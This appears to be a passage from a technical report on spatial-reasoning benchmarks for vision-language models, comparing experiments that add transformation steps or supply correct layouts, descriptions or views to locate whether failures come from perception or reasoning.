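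A model can learn these patterns without training on the test questions. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other rooms, then trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7), so the advantage from seeing the video grew by only 1.6 points.

This matters for the specialised models that now score above 70. Their developers train them on large sets of spatial questions, and the bigger of SpatialSpeak's two training runs included VSI-590K, a dataset made for this kind of question. The gain may come partly from a real improvement in handling video and partly from better guesses about what is typical, such as how many chairs a room usually has. Without a matching blind score, we can't tell how much each contributed to the score of 73.0. That score also isn't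 comparable with the score of a general-purpose model that has had no such training.

Brown and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmark. They used filters written by hand for each type of question to remove 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, mostly ones with a predictable answer. On the remaining questions, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B scored 48.7 with video and 32.0 without, so the advantage from video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. They don't regard the reduced set as clean, and they haven't repeated the full audit on it. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2.3% of the easy ones. A model's average can therefore differ between the original and reduced sets for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

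## Experiments that change one step of the question

SIBench's levels differ in their images, answer formats and questions, so a gap between their average scores could have several causes. A more controlled design keeps the scenes and answer options as similar as possible, adds one operation to the question, and attributes any drop in accuracy to that operation. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) applied the idea to pictures in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* They used sets of photographs that show the same objects in different arrangements, such as a dog under a table and on top of it, so a model can't succeed by knowing which arrangement is more common. Newer experiments apply the idea to questions. For example, the model first has to say where a cup is relative to a book, and then where the cup would be if someone moved it.

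A model can score lower on the second question even if it can carry out the move, because an extra step also gives earlier perceptual errors more chances to affect the answer. Suppose a model transforms layouts perfectly but places each object correctly only 90% of the time, with independent errors. It will have every object right in 81% of questions about two objects but only 66% of questions about four. An operation that adds two objects to a two-object question therefore lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though the model performs the operation perfectly. The operation may also need information that the simpler question didn't, such as an actual distance.

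### Moving one object or turning the whole room

*SpaceCast-Bench*, released in October 2026, is the largest of these experiments. It divides prediction into three steps: observe the scene, transform it, and infer the answer in the new scene. Its 3,862 questions cover 182 indoor scenes and fall into 16 types at three levels. In static questions, the scene doesn't change. In local questions, one object slides, moves around another object, or is removed. In global questions, the whole layout turns by 90, 180 or 270 degrees while the camera stays put. The model receives only photographs of the original scene.

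Most questions also require the model to combine photographs. For each of these questions, the team chose two views, one showing some of the relevant objects and the other showing the rest. They usually linked the two with up to six "bridge" views taken in between. Removing the bridge views lowered average accuracy across six models from 39.9% to 34.6% on directions in the room's frame, and had a smaller effect in the other two frames.

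The answers come from 3D scans that record the surface of each object and the position of each camera. A program applies the change to the scanned geometry and recomputes the relation:

- For direction, it projects the centres of two objects onto the floor and assigns the line between them to one of eight 45-degree sectors. A separate rule covers "above" and "below".
- For distance, it finds the shortest gap between two surfaces and sorts it into one of four ranges, from under 1 m to over 3.3 m.
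- For occlusion, it traces rays from the camera to the object and checks whether something else is in the way.
- For attachment, it uses a graph of which objects rest on or are fixed to which others, so a computer mouse moves with the table under it.

The program discards cases close to a boundary. At least two people then checked each question, and they agreed on 98.9% of those with a single answer. The change alters the correct answer in 2,217 of the 2,494 local and global questions. A model that ignored the change and described the original scene perfectly would get about 11% of them right, which is worse than guessing.

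Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 58.0%, the highest of the 21 models, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for random choice. It scored about 67% on static questions, 45% on local ones and 69% on global ones. Qwen3.7-Plus showed the same pattern, with 64%, 43% and 67%. Perception isn't solved, since Gemini 3.5 Flash got a third of the static questions wrong. Not every transformation is hard for it either, because its score didn't drop on the global questions, which turn the whole room.

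The levels aren't perfectly matched, though. All the global questions are about direction, while the static level also includes distance, occlusion and attachment. Comparing the same relation across levels gives a less tidy picture, as these scores for Qwen3.7-Plus show:

| Relation | Original scene | One object slides | Whole room turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, camera's frame | 50.8% | 49.8% | 61.2% |
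| Direction, room's frame | 68.1% | 55.3% | 51.9% |
| Direction, object's frame | 44.2% | 34.4% | 86.7% |
| Distance | 59.9% | 42.8% | not asked |

Sliding an object barely changed accuracy in the camera's frame but lowered accuracy on distance by 17 points. Turning the room lowered accuracy in the room's frame, so the high global average is due in large part to the object's frame.

One reason a turn can be easier than a slide is that its result can be worked out without knowing distances. Let v be the arrow from the book to the cup. Turning the room turns v by the same angle, so the new direction depends only on the old one. Sliding the cup by d changes the arrow to v + d, whose direction also depends on the length of v. Suppose the cup is 12 cm to the left of the book and 20 cm beyond it. After a half turn of the room, the cup is to the right of the book and nearer to the camera. If the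 cup instead slides 5 cm to the right, it is still left of the book, but if it slides 30 cm, it ends up on the right. A model that has extracted only "left and behind" can answer the question about the turn but has to guess about the slide. Low local scores could therefore come from missing distances, which would be a failure of extraction or access.

Local questions can also require a different kind of inference. In one, a table slides and the model must work out where the mouse on it ends up relative to a bottle. Models often answered as if the mouse hadn't moved, or gave the table's direction of movement as the mouse's final position, and better distance estimates wouldn't fix either error.

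The 86.7% in the object's frame is suspicious. In the static version, the viewer stands at one object and faces a second, and the model has to give the direction of a third. In the global version, the room has turned but the viewer still faces the original way. This ought to be at least as hard, yet Qwen3.7-Plus scored almost twice as high on it. A version of the small model Qwen3-VL-4B, trained by reinforcement learning on questions of this kind, improved even more, from 7.6% on the static version to 63.7% on the global one. That model can't have been working out the static answer correctly and then rotating it. Two consistent errors may have cancelled out, or the questions may contain a shortcut. For example, if the third object is usually roughly ahead of the viewer, a model could guess "right" from the words "90 degrees clockwise". *SpaceCast-Bench* compares models with people and random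 choice but not with models that receive no images, so its scores can't show whether such a shortcut exists. Until someone runs that test, the global average is weak evidence that models can transform a whole layout.

The static level is also a poor measure of perception. Its object-frame questions require a change of viewpoint, and its attachment questions ask what else would move if an object were relocated. This report counts both as inference. *MindEdit-Bench* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem with its baseline. It gave 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three phone photographs of a room and 8 to 24 answer options. Two tasks count as perception, two require a new viewpoint and two require imagining that an object moves. The average score across models was between 8% and 31% on every task, while the majority vote of three people scored between 81% and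 97%. But the perception tasks ask which objects are closest together across several views and how the camera moved between photographs, so they also require the model to combine views.

### Supplying the layout or the outcome

*SpaceCast-Bench* gave six models extra information to try to find out which step fails. Adding a text description of the original 3D layout raised accuracy by 30.7 points for proprietary models and 10.9 points for general-purpose open-weight models, but lowered it by 3.3 points for models with special spatial training. A bird's-eye image of the layout also helped the first two groups, but much less than the text did.

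The text describes the scene before the change, so the model still has to carry out the transformation. The two proprietary models that the team profiles in detail, GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.7-Plus, average about 51% on the benchmark. If the gain applies to them, they would reach roughly 82%, not far below human accuracy. That would count against the explanation that these models fail at the computation, although a layout given in numbers reduces a slide to simple addition. The two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3.5-27B, would rise from about 37% to 48%. They would still get about half the questions wrong even with the layout, which suggests that they struggle with the computation or can't make use of long descriptions.

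The team also supplied pictures of the outcome, made by image generators. These had small and inconsistent effects, partly because many were bad. In an audit of 600 local questions, generation failures such as deformed or missing objects accompanied 80.3% of the wrong answers with Qwen-Image-Edit and 38.3% with GPT-image-2. Most wrong answers with GPT-image-2 therefore came with a usable picture, and the model may have failed to connect that picture to the original photographs. The IMAGIREP experiment avoids the problem of bad pictures by supplying correct views.

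Using a photograph of the real outcome also avoids this problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBench*, used recordings of robots moving objects on tables. They gave the model a photograph taken before a movement and a written description of the movement, and asked about the resulting scene. They then asked the same question about a photograph taken after the movement, so the model didn't have to imagine the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.1 points lower with the first photograph than with the second, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.0 points lower, and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B scored 13.0 points lower.

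Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.7% when it had to imagine the outcome and about 56% when it could see the outcome, where chance is 38%. Most of its errors remained when the answer was visible, so a general failure to predict can't be its main problem. The gaps for the two proprietary models are small in absolute terms and uncertain. Liu and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.1 on only a fifth of the 1,083 questions, so its 5.0-point gap corresponds to about 11 answers.

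These results also show how much the strongest models have improved. On *CausalSpatial*, an earlier test of what happens when an object moves, GPT-5 scored 54% and people scored 84%. On the real tabletops, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% at its highest reasoning setting and people scored 77.2%. The tests differ, and the tabletop questions remove the problem of unknown scale by giving each movement in centimetres and the width of a visible object. In simulated rooms, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2%, slightly below the human score of 64.2%, although the human figure comes from only 120 answers. The model scored 98.0% there on left and right but 39.7% on counting how many objects would be near another one, so judgements that depend on distance still seem difficult for it.

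### What training changed

Training is another way to separate the steps. *SpaceCast-Bench* froze the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B and fine-tuned the connector and small add-on layers in the language model on 12,249 questions about other rooms. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 65.7% overall, from 39.9% to 76.7% on static questions, from 33.7% to 54.0% on local ones and from 22.8% to 70.8% on global ones.

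The model may have learned regularities in the answers, so this gain is weaker evidence against the extraction explanation than such a large gain with a frozen encoder would normally be. Average accuracy rose by 31.7 points on the kinds of questions it was trained on, but by only 4.6 points, from 33.5% to 38.1%, on question types from six other benchmarks. On static questions, accuracy in the object's frame also rose from 6.0%, the model's lowest for any frame, to 88.8%, its highest. Chance is 25% with four options, so a score of 6.0% means that the model was consistently making the same mistake, which may be easy to correct without any better understanding of the room.

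The gains on local questions were uneven. After training, the model scored 70.6% on directions in the camera's frame when an object slid, but 40.2% on directions in an object's frame. The wording may explain part of this difference. To answer an object-frame question, the model must fix the initial forward and right axes of two objects, move one object along its own axes, and then give a direction along the other's, so the experiment changes several steps at once. The trained model also scored lower on distance after a slide (44.6%) than in the original scene (68.0%), and those two questions differ much less in wording.

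Asking for a chain of thought raised Qwen3.7-Plus's accuracy on global questions and lowered it on static and local ones. The effects were reversed for Qwen3-VL-4B.

### From one object to another viewpoint

In *SpinBench*, Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026) broke one hard ability, working out how a scene looks from another side, into simpler abilities that it seems to require. Their 2,739 questions ask, among other things, whether two pictures show the same object, how two objects relate in one picture, which way an object slid or turned between two pictures, and how an object would look after a stated rotation. They tested 43 models and report Cohen's kappa, which works like the correction for guessing in the previous section and is negative when results are worse than chance. GPT-5 had the highest overall accuracy.

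| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the odd one out among four views | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Left or right in one picture | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Did the object slide left or right? | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Which way did the household object turn? | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Choose the picture taken from another side | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Left or right as seen from the side | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
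| The same, with the original relation stated in words | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

In the fourth row, the model sees an object before and after a turn and has to say which way it turned. GPT-5 is close to chance on this task but nearly perfect when the object slides instead. Because the model is given both views, this result is evidence against the idea that models see well and fail only when they have to imagine something. A slide changes where the object is in the picture, but a turn changes which parts of it face the camera, so the model has to match surfaces across the two views.

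The last two rows give the clearest evidence for the computation explanation. If the cup is farther from the camera than the book, someone looking at the table from its left side sees the cup on the left. Zhang and colleagues included the relation from the camera's viewpoint in the prompt, so the model no longer had to read it from the image. GPT-5's score rose from 0.38 to 0.53, which is equivalent to going from 69% to about 77% correct with two options. Misreading the image can therefore explain only part of the shortfall.

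The task is much easier from behind, because near and far swap. With the relation stated, GPT-5 and GPT-4o both scored 1.00 on that version, although GPT-4o scored −0.12 on the view from the side. Zhang and colleagues take the near-perfect scores of seven models with the relation stated as evidence that models can learn this kind of reasoning. But GPT-4o's two scores suggest that it had learned to reverse the relation and couldn't handle a quarter turn. Four small models got fewer than 10% of the questions about the view from behind right, perhaps because they repeated the relation in the prompt instead of reversing it.

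Frames of reference caused a separate problem. In one task a person turns their head, and the question specifies whether "left" means the viewer's left or the person's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.94 for the viewer's left and −0.66 for the person's, which is about 17% correct. These questions state the frame, unlike the sofa instruction discussed earlier, so ordinary English usage doesn't explain the error. GPT-5 was more balanced, at 0.63 and 0.55. People also had trouble with this task, scoring 0.25 for the viewer's left and 0.61 for the person's own.

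Giving models more visual detail or depth information did not help. Zhang and colleagues limited images to 256 pixels in the main test, but using nearly ten times as many pixels brought no systematic gain. Placing an estimated depth map beside each picture lowered accuracy for almost every model tested, possibly because models rarely see such maps in training. Writing out its reasoning helped Cosmos-Reason1-7B, whose score on the view from behind rose from 0 to 0.60 when the relation was stated, but two smaller models gained much less on average.

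### Puzzles with a fully specified state

Lin (2026), in *StateSight*, generated 900 clean images from exact descriptions to remove the doubt that photographs leave about what a model could have known. In the first task, the model says which face of an unfolded cube ends up opposite a highlighted one. In the second, it counts the cubes in a tower, including hidden ones that support others. In the third, it counts the separate groups of grey cells in a 10-by-10 grid, where cells that share an edge belong to the same group.

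| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold the cube | 59.3% | 53.3% | 80.8% |
| Count the cubes | 33.3% | 18.7% | 68.8% |
| Count the groups | 28.3% | 7.3% | 64.3% |

Models did best on the cube task, which requires a mental transformation, and worst on the grid task, where everything is visible. The answer format explains some of this gap, since a guess among the cube's five other faces is right 20% of the time, while a guessed count is rarely right. But GPT-5.5's cube score is still 49% after correction for guessing, well above its grid score.

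The scores are weak evidence of what these models can do at their best, because Lin switched off their reasoning, limited the length of their answers and set GPT-5.5 to process images at low detail. Counting groups in a grid means keeping track of many cells in sequence, which is hard without intermediate steps. People, who weren't allowed to draw, also found it the hardest task.

In a separate run, Lin asked the models to explain their answers to 30 items per task. Of 116 wrong responses, 72 contained a wrong reconstruction of the image and 41 a faulty procedure. An automatic system sorted the responses, and, as with VSI-Bench, written explanations are doubtful evidence of how the models reached their answers. But the exact state of each image is known, so the descriptions can be checked against it, which makes this sorting more informative than asking examiners to interpret explanations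 of a video.

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) supports the view that grids cause perceptual errors. It tested models from three families on copying 15-by-15 grids, with the filled cells drawn either as "#" characters or as solid squares. Both versions were images with the same information. Accuracy on the squares was 60–73%, but 58–89% of the cells were empty, so a model could score about as well by calling every cell empty. The F1 score for filled cells, which penalises both missed cells and empty cells reported as filled, was 29–39% for squares, 34 to 54 points lower than for characters. The task requires no transformation, so the difference must come from how models read the two kinds of mark.

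### The same relation in different words

All these experiments compare a hard question with an easy one, so they need an easy question that is dependable. In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that such a question exists. Their TableTest dataset contains images of two objects side by side on a table, covering all 4,032 ordered pairings of 64 objects. They asked three open models about left and right in eight ways. Each model could name at least 96% of the objects when they appeared alone.

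The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 correctly answered 98% of questions such as "Is the blender to the left of or to the right of the cupcake?" When it had to fill in the missing word in "The blender is to the [blank] of the cupcake", it scored 74%. When it had to pick a false statement from four options, two of which were false, it scored 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models also did better at confirming true statements (88%) than at rejecting false ones (66%).

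Llama 3.2's 98% score shows that it could extract the relation from these images, so its failures with other wordings fit the access explanation better than the extraction explanation. The wording alone doesn't explain those failures, because the model scored 93% on the missing word and 85% on the false statements when Khemlani and colleagues replaced the picture with a description. The model seems to have had trouble using information from the image in the form that the question required.

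Adding an operation to a question always changes its wording, so the effect of wording matters for every experiment in this section. If a rewording with the same meaning can lower a score by 24 points, a drop of 20 points after adding "imagine moving the cup" isn't clear evidence of a failure to imagine the move. One safeguard is to ask several related questions about the same objects and check whether the answers agree, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* does with its block counts.

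The models in TableTest are old and small, and rewording affects newer ones much less. In SpinBench, GPT-5 was consistent on 97.1% of paired questions with equivalent meanings and the weakest models on less than 30%, although two wrong answers also count as consistent. Left and right still caused errors for Claude 4.6, which scored 76% on "left of" and 83% on "right of" in *SpatialChain* (2026), whose test set favours complex cases. GPT-6 Astra's 98.0% on left and right after an imagined movement suggests that this weakness has nearly disappeared in the strongest models. The weakness remains a serious objection to results from small open-weight models, including the Qwen3-VL-4B training results above.

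## Experiments that hand the model correct spatial information

A researcher can keep the question the same and give the model correct spatial information about the scene, in words, numbers or a clearer picture, then count how many wrong answers become right. If answers improve, the model had trouble getting that information from the image, and if some errors remain, a later step also fails.

VSP, a 2024 spatial planning benchmark by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, is an early form of the method. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that models plan better from a text description than from an image of the same environment. The text layouts in *SpaceCast-Bench* are a more recent example.

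The main objection is that a description does part of the model's work. The table photograph also contains a pencil, a cup, shadows and wood grain. Whoever writes "the bowl is to the right of the book" has decided which objects matter and has expressed their relative position in a word that the question uses. A model could extract every position correctly and still fail to pick out the relevant ones, and the description would fix that failure too. A large gain can therefore come partly from help with selection, which could reasonably be called reasoning, as well as from help with extraction or access.

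### Repairing perception and reasoning separately

One safeguard is to have someone describe the picture without knowing the question. *Perception or Reasoning?* includes this safeguard in PARA (Perception and Reasoning Attribution), a method released in October 2026. PARA applies two repairs to each question that a model got wrong.

The first repair improves the visual information. A stronger model, either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6-Luna, describes the image in exhaustive detail without seeing the question. The original model then answers again, once from the description alone and once from the image and description together. The error counts as repaired if either answer is correct.

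The second repair improves the reasoning. The original model describes the image, again without seeing the question, and the stronger model answers from that description. The repair counts only if the stronger model can also answer from the image itself.

If F is the set of wrong answers, P the ones that better visual information repairs and R the ones that better reasoning repairs, PARA reports two shares:

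perceptual share = |P| / |F|, reasoning share = |R| / |F|

These shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model got 100 questions wrong, and a better description fixes 60 of them while a stronger reasoner fixes 50. If either one fixes 35 of the questions, then only the description fixes 25, only the reasoner fixes 15, and neither fixes the remaining 25. The shares add up to 110%, even though some questions remain wrong under both repairs.

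Either repair alone can sometimes correct the model's answer to the same question, because clear information makes reasoning easier. If the model's own description says that the bowl is "near the right-hand edge of the table, past the book", a strong reasoner can still work out the view from the chair. A weaker one might manage it only after reading that the bowl is to the right of the book. Other questions need both repairs, and PARA counts these as repaired by neither, because each repair alone leaves the other weakness in place.

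The paper applied PARA to four open-weight models on 17 benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. The closest to spatial reasoning is BLINK, which tests depth, matching points between pictures and combining views. The published figures for BLINK include enough about the overlap to work out all four groups, to within a point or two:

| Model | Only the description repairs it | Only the reasoner repairs it | Either repairs it | Neither repairs it |
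|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35% | 16% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39% | 9% | 15% | 37% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39% | 3% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33% | 11% | 28% | 28% |

For every model, better visual information corrects more errors than better reasoning does. But on MMMU, which tests academic subjects, better reasoning corrects more errors for all four models.

The comparison favours perception, however, because the perceptual repair allows more attempts. With two describers and two ways of presenting each description, a model can answer each question up to four times. The reasoning repair allows two attempts and then applies an extra check. On questions with four options, a model that guessed afresh each time would get at least one of four attempts right 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), but at least one of two only 44% of the time. Real models tend to repeat their answers, so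 their advantage from extra attempts must be smaller. But the perceptual share on BLINK exceeds the reasoning share by only 19 points for Qwen3-VL-2B and 22 for Gemma 3 27B, less than the 24 points that guessing could produce. The gaps of 30 and 36 points for the other two models are harder to explain by extra attempts.

The reasoning repair also depends on how much of the image the original model's description captures. In the paper's check, each model answered from its own description instead of the image. Average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points, so the descriptions keep most of what the models normally use. They would still leave out any geometry that a model has encoded but can't access. PARA's perceptual share therefore includes both failures to extract geometry from the image and failures to access geometry the model has already encoded.

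### Geometry, grids and abstract puzzles

*Challenging VLMs' Structural Spatial Intelligence through Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains. Its benchmark, SIRI-Bench, turns 9,078 school problems in solid geometry into short videos of objects in furnished rooms. One original problem describes a cone with its top cut off, gives both radii and the length of the sloping side, and asks for the shortest path around it from a given point. The video version calls the shape only "the object" and leaves out the measurements, so the model has to recognise the shape and estimate its dimensions as the camera circles it.

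Song and colleagues compared three language models given the full problem as text with three closely related VLMs given the video. The language models came within 20% of the correct answer on 89.2%, 64.0% and 28.9% of problems, and the VLMs did so on 18.4%, 16.4% and 12.7%. At least the two stronger language models could do most of the mathematics, so the difficulty in the video version seems to come mainly from the missing shapes and measurements. Basic recognition is part of the problem, since another language model that checked GPT-4o's written solutions found the wrong type of shape in nearly 79% of them.

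The two models in each pair are related but not identical, so some of the gap could come from differences in training. The text also supplies exact lengths that nobody could read from a video, although the furniture in the background gives some clues to size. Small errors in length then grow in the calculation. If every length is estimated 10% too long, the volume comes out 33% too large, which is outside the 20% margin. In a comparison of five models, each came within 40% of the correct answer on fewer than a fifth of the volume problems. The best VLM, Doubao-1.6-Vision, met that 40% margin on about 40% of problems about angles and ratios, which don't depend on absolute size. People who tried seven of the video problems came within 20% only slightly more than 30% of the time. Part of the gap between text and video therefore comes from requiring precise measurements that people usually can't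 make either.

Flat grids remove the problem of unknown size. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking copied grids far better when "#" characters marked the filled cells than when solid squares did. A follow-up on three of the 15 grids added a "1" to each filled square and a "0" to each empty one. Claude's F1 score rose from about 35% to 80%, Gemini's from about 29% to 86%, and ChatGPT's from about 39% to 51%. The paper describes ChatGPT's result as a decline, but the scores it reports are higher with the labels on all three grids. Drawing lines between the cells hardly helped Claude, so clearer boundaries alone can't explain the benefit of the labels.

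The labels gave the models written characters, which they read well, in place of something they read badly. This is strong evidence of a visual weakness in these three models, although 15 grids is a small sample and the study didn't test systems from late 2026.

On harder tests, a failure to read the picture can look like a failure of reasoning. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which researchers often treat as a test of general reasoning, consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates perception from reasoning on three sets of puzzles in the same style, Mini-ARC, ACRE and Bongard-LOGO. First, a model describes each image separately, because a model that saw them together might notice the rule and include it in its descriptions.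 Then a model looks for the rule using only the descriptions.

Wang and colleagues compared this procedure with the usual one, in which a model sees all the images and answers directly, and concluded that perception is the main cause of the models' poor scores. They also read the models' written reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to perceptual errors, whereas examiners of VSI-Bench attributed 71% to spatial reasoning. The tests differ, and so does what the examiners could check. An ARC-style picture has a definite content, so an examiner can see whether the model described it wrongly. The VSI-Bench examiners counted a wrong distance as a reasoning error whatever its cause.

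### A correct map of the room

GraFT, the system Du and colleagues used to give OpenAI's o3 computed answers on VSI-Bench, works from a scene graph, which lists the objects in a building with the position, size and orientation of a box around each one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 33.0 on VSI-Bench from the video alone. With GraFT, it averaged 50.0 when detection software built the graph from a 3D reconstruction, and 76.6 when the graph was a correct one taken from human annotations. Only the accuracy of the graph differed between the two GraFT results, and Du and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck.

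Perception is the main bottleneck for GraFT, but this provides little evidence about the model's own reasoning. For questions about counts, sizes and distances, the model chooses a tool, and a program computes the answer from the boxes. For questions about direction, the system gives the model a map already turned to match the viewer's position, along with each object's coordinates relative to that viewer. If the television is at −2.2 metres on the left-right axis, the model only has to know that negative means left.

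Du and colleagues also ran a more informative condition, in which the model read the graph as text and did the calculation itself. These are the average scores on five types of question about counts, sizes and distances:

| Input | o3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.2 | 36.8 |
| Detected graph, as text | 56.5 | 39.3 |
| Correct graph, as text | 89.3 | 55.4 |
| Correct graph, with tools | 95.2 | 92.3 |

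Given correct numbers, o3 could do nearly all of the computation. Its low score from video therefore fits the extraction and access explanations much better than the computation explanation. The small gain from the detected graph shows that the information has to be accurate, not just conveniently formatted.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, scored 40.0 from the video but only 20.0 from the correct graph when it had to say which of several objects was nearest to another. On the same questions, o3 scored 92.7 with the graph. The smaller model had the right numbers but couldn't use them, either because it couldn't calculate the distances or because it couldn't find the ones it needed in a long list.

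The same paper also measures how much selecting the relevant objects helps. On questions about direction, o3 scored 49.4 from video and 52.8 from a correct bird's-eye map that showed every object in the scene graph. When the map showed only the objects relevant to the question, the score rose to 91.3. Turning the map to face the viewer's way added 4.0 points, and an arrow from the viewer to the target added 0.8. Most of the gain therefore came from removing irrelevant objects. A crowded map may be hard to read, so part of the problem may also be visual. Either way, comparing only the video with the final map would attribute the gain to correct geometry, which added just 3.4 points by itself.

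Newer models have less to gain from such help. In scores that Du and colleagues collected, GPT-6 Astra averages 73.1 on VSI-Bench from video alone, close to what Qwen2.5-VL-7B achieves with GraFT and a correct graph. GraFT with the correct graph raises GPT-6 Astra's average to 89.5 but lowers its route-planning score from 87.6 to 66.0. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, apparently plans routes better from the video than from GraFT's map and list of steps.

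### When words are not enough

Models can do poorly on spatial problems given entirely in words, which suggests that perception is not their only difficulty. SPaRC tests this with path puzzles on small grids. The solver draws one continuous line from a start point to an exit. The line can't cross itself and must obey the symbols on the board, such as by passing through every dot and separating stones of different colours. Kaesberg and colleagues gave 500 puzzles to seven open-weight models. In text form, the best model, Qwen 3.5 397B, solved 38.0%, while people solved 98%. Four of the seven models solved fewer than 10%.

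The text removes the need to recognise anything, but it also breaks the board into rows, so a model has to work out which cells touch above and below. To see how much the format matters, Kaesberg and colleagues kept the puzzles as pictures and added increasingly explicit visual aids. The three strongest models solved these shares of the puzzles:

| Presentation | Qwen 3.5 397B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
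|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 14.4% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| Start and exit marked with letters | 32.6% | 23.0% | 9.2% |
| Coordinates printed in every cell | 47.8% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Symbols also replaced by words | 48.4% | 37.6% | 26.2% |
| Text only | 38.0% | 33.9% | 16.6% |

Scores on the original picture clearly understate what the models can do. On average, 11.8% of the paths they drew on it joined the correct start and exit, compared with around 90% once the cells had coordinates. When Qwen 3.5 397B had to copy the original board instead of solving it, it recognised only 21% of the gaps, where the line may not pass, and mistook 65% of them for ordinary path. All three models also did better with the most helpful pictures than with text. A model's score on a text description is therefore not an upper limit on its reasoning ability, and a low score on text alone exaggerates the weakness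 of its reasoning.

Some of the improvement has little to do with seeing the board. A model must answer with a list of coordinates, so printing them in the cells also helps it write down a path it has already found. Adding grid lines and an empty margin, with no change to the puzzle, lowered Qwen 3.5 397B's score from 14.4% to 4.4%. The models often gave start and end points one step away from the correct cell, apparently because they counted the margin as part of the board. Putting coordinate labels in the same margin raised the score to 16.8%. Difficulty in writing the coordinates therefore accounts for part of the low score on the original picture.

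Even with the best presentation, Qwen 3.5 397B failed on more than half of the puzzles, and accuracy fell steadily as the puzzles became harder. These failures are good evidence that the reasoning itself fails, at least for open-weight models. Kaesberg and colleagues didn't test the leading proprietary systems. SPaRC also requires searching many possible paths under several rules at once, which is much harder than deciding what is on someone's left.

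Everyday spatial questions give a more mixed picture. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, wrote nearly 3,900 questions about rooms, streets, robots and floor plans, with a text description in place of each image. Their benchmark is called SiT-Bench. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score, 59.46%, compared with 74.42% for people and 27.30% for random choice. The average hides large differences between tasks:

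| Task, entirely in words | Gemini 3 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how the observer or an object moved | 92.8% | 83.0% |
| Take another viewpoint | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Rotate an arrangement mentally | 45.0% | 68.0% |
| Count objects across overlapping views | 38.9% | 73.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash matched people at taking another viewpoint, the ability that VLMs seem to lack most when they work from images. This is evidence against a general inability to change viewpoint. Its failures were more specific, as in counting objects across views, where a model has to recognise that a mixer at the edge of one view is the same mixer that appears in the next. In some wrong answers, models identified the overlap correctly but added up the total wrongly.

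Models wrote the descriptions, so these scores don't measure reasoning alone. Guo and colleagues had another model filter out questions that a description couldn't answer, and human experts reviewed the rest, but people still missed a quarter of the questions. Some descriptions may therefore have left out needed information. The answer format may also have affected some scores. Gemini 3 Flash scored 34% on puzzles about assembling toy bricks, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 84% with its reasoning mode on, and it seems unlikely that the smaller model reasons so much better about bricks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* avoids faulty descriptions by supplying exact block counts as text.

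### Supplying the view that the model would have to imagine

For a question about another viewpoint, researchers can give the model an actual image from that viewpoint instead of a description. The model then doesn't have to infer the view, but it still has to read the answer from the image. If models perceive images well and fail only at inferring other views, the correct image should fix nearly all of their errors.

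Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Representing the Unseen*, tested this with IMAGIREP, a set of 922 four-option questions about scanned buildings. In the larger part of the test, the model sees a photograph, reads an instruction to walk somewhere and turn, and answers a question about the scene from the new position. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 31.0% from the question alone, 57.2% with the starting photograph and 66.1% when it also had the true view from the end of the walk. Adding the true view therefore reduced its errors by only about a fifth. In the other part, which asks the model to combine several photographs, the true view raised its score from 68.0% to 75.7%.

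The effect depended heavily on what the question asked. GPT-6.1-sol's accuracy changed as follows on four types of question about the end of a walk:

| Question | Starting photograph | With the true final view |
|---|---|---|
| Is the starting area still visible? | 39.4% | 64.4% |
| Which object is nearest? | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| In which direction is an object? | 70.0% | 82.9% |
| Which object is farthest? | 68.4% | 58.2% |

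Correct visual evidence made the model worse on the 98 farthest-object questions, with a net loss of ten correct answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash barely changed on them, from 66.3% to 65.3%, so the drop may be specific to one model. One possible reason for the drop is that the final view draws attention to the objects in it, while the farthest object may be outside the frame. The top row is stronger evidence against the idea that models fail only at imagining a view, because GPT-6.1-sol had a view from the right position and still got more than a third of the questions about what was visible wrong.

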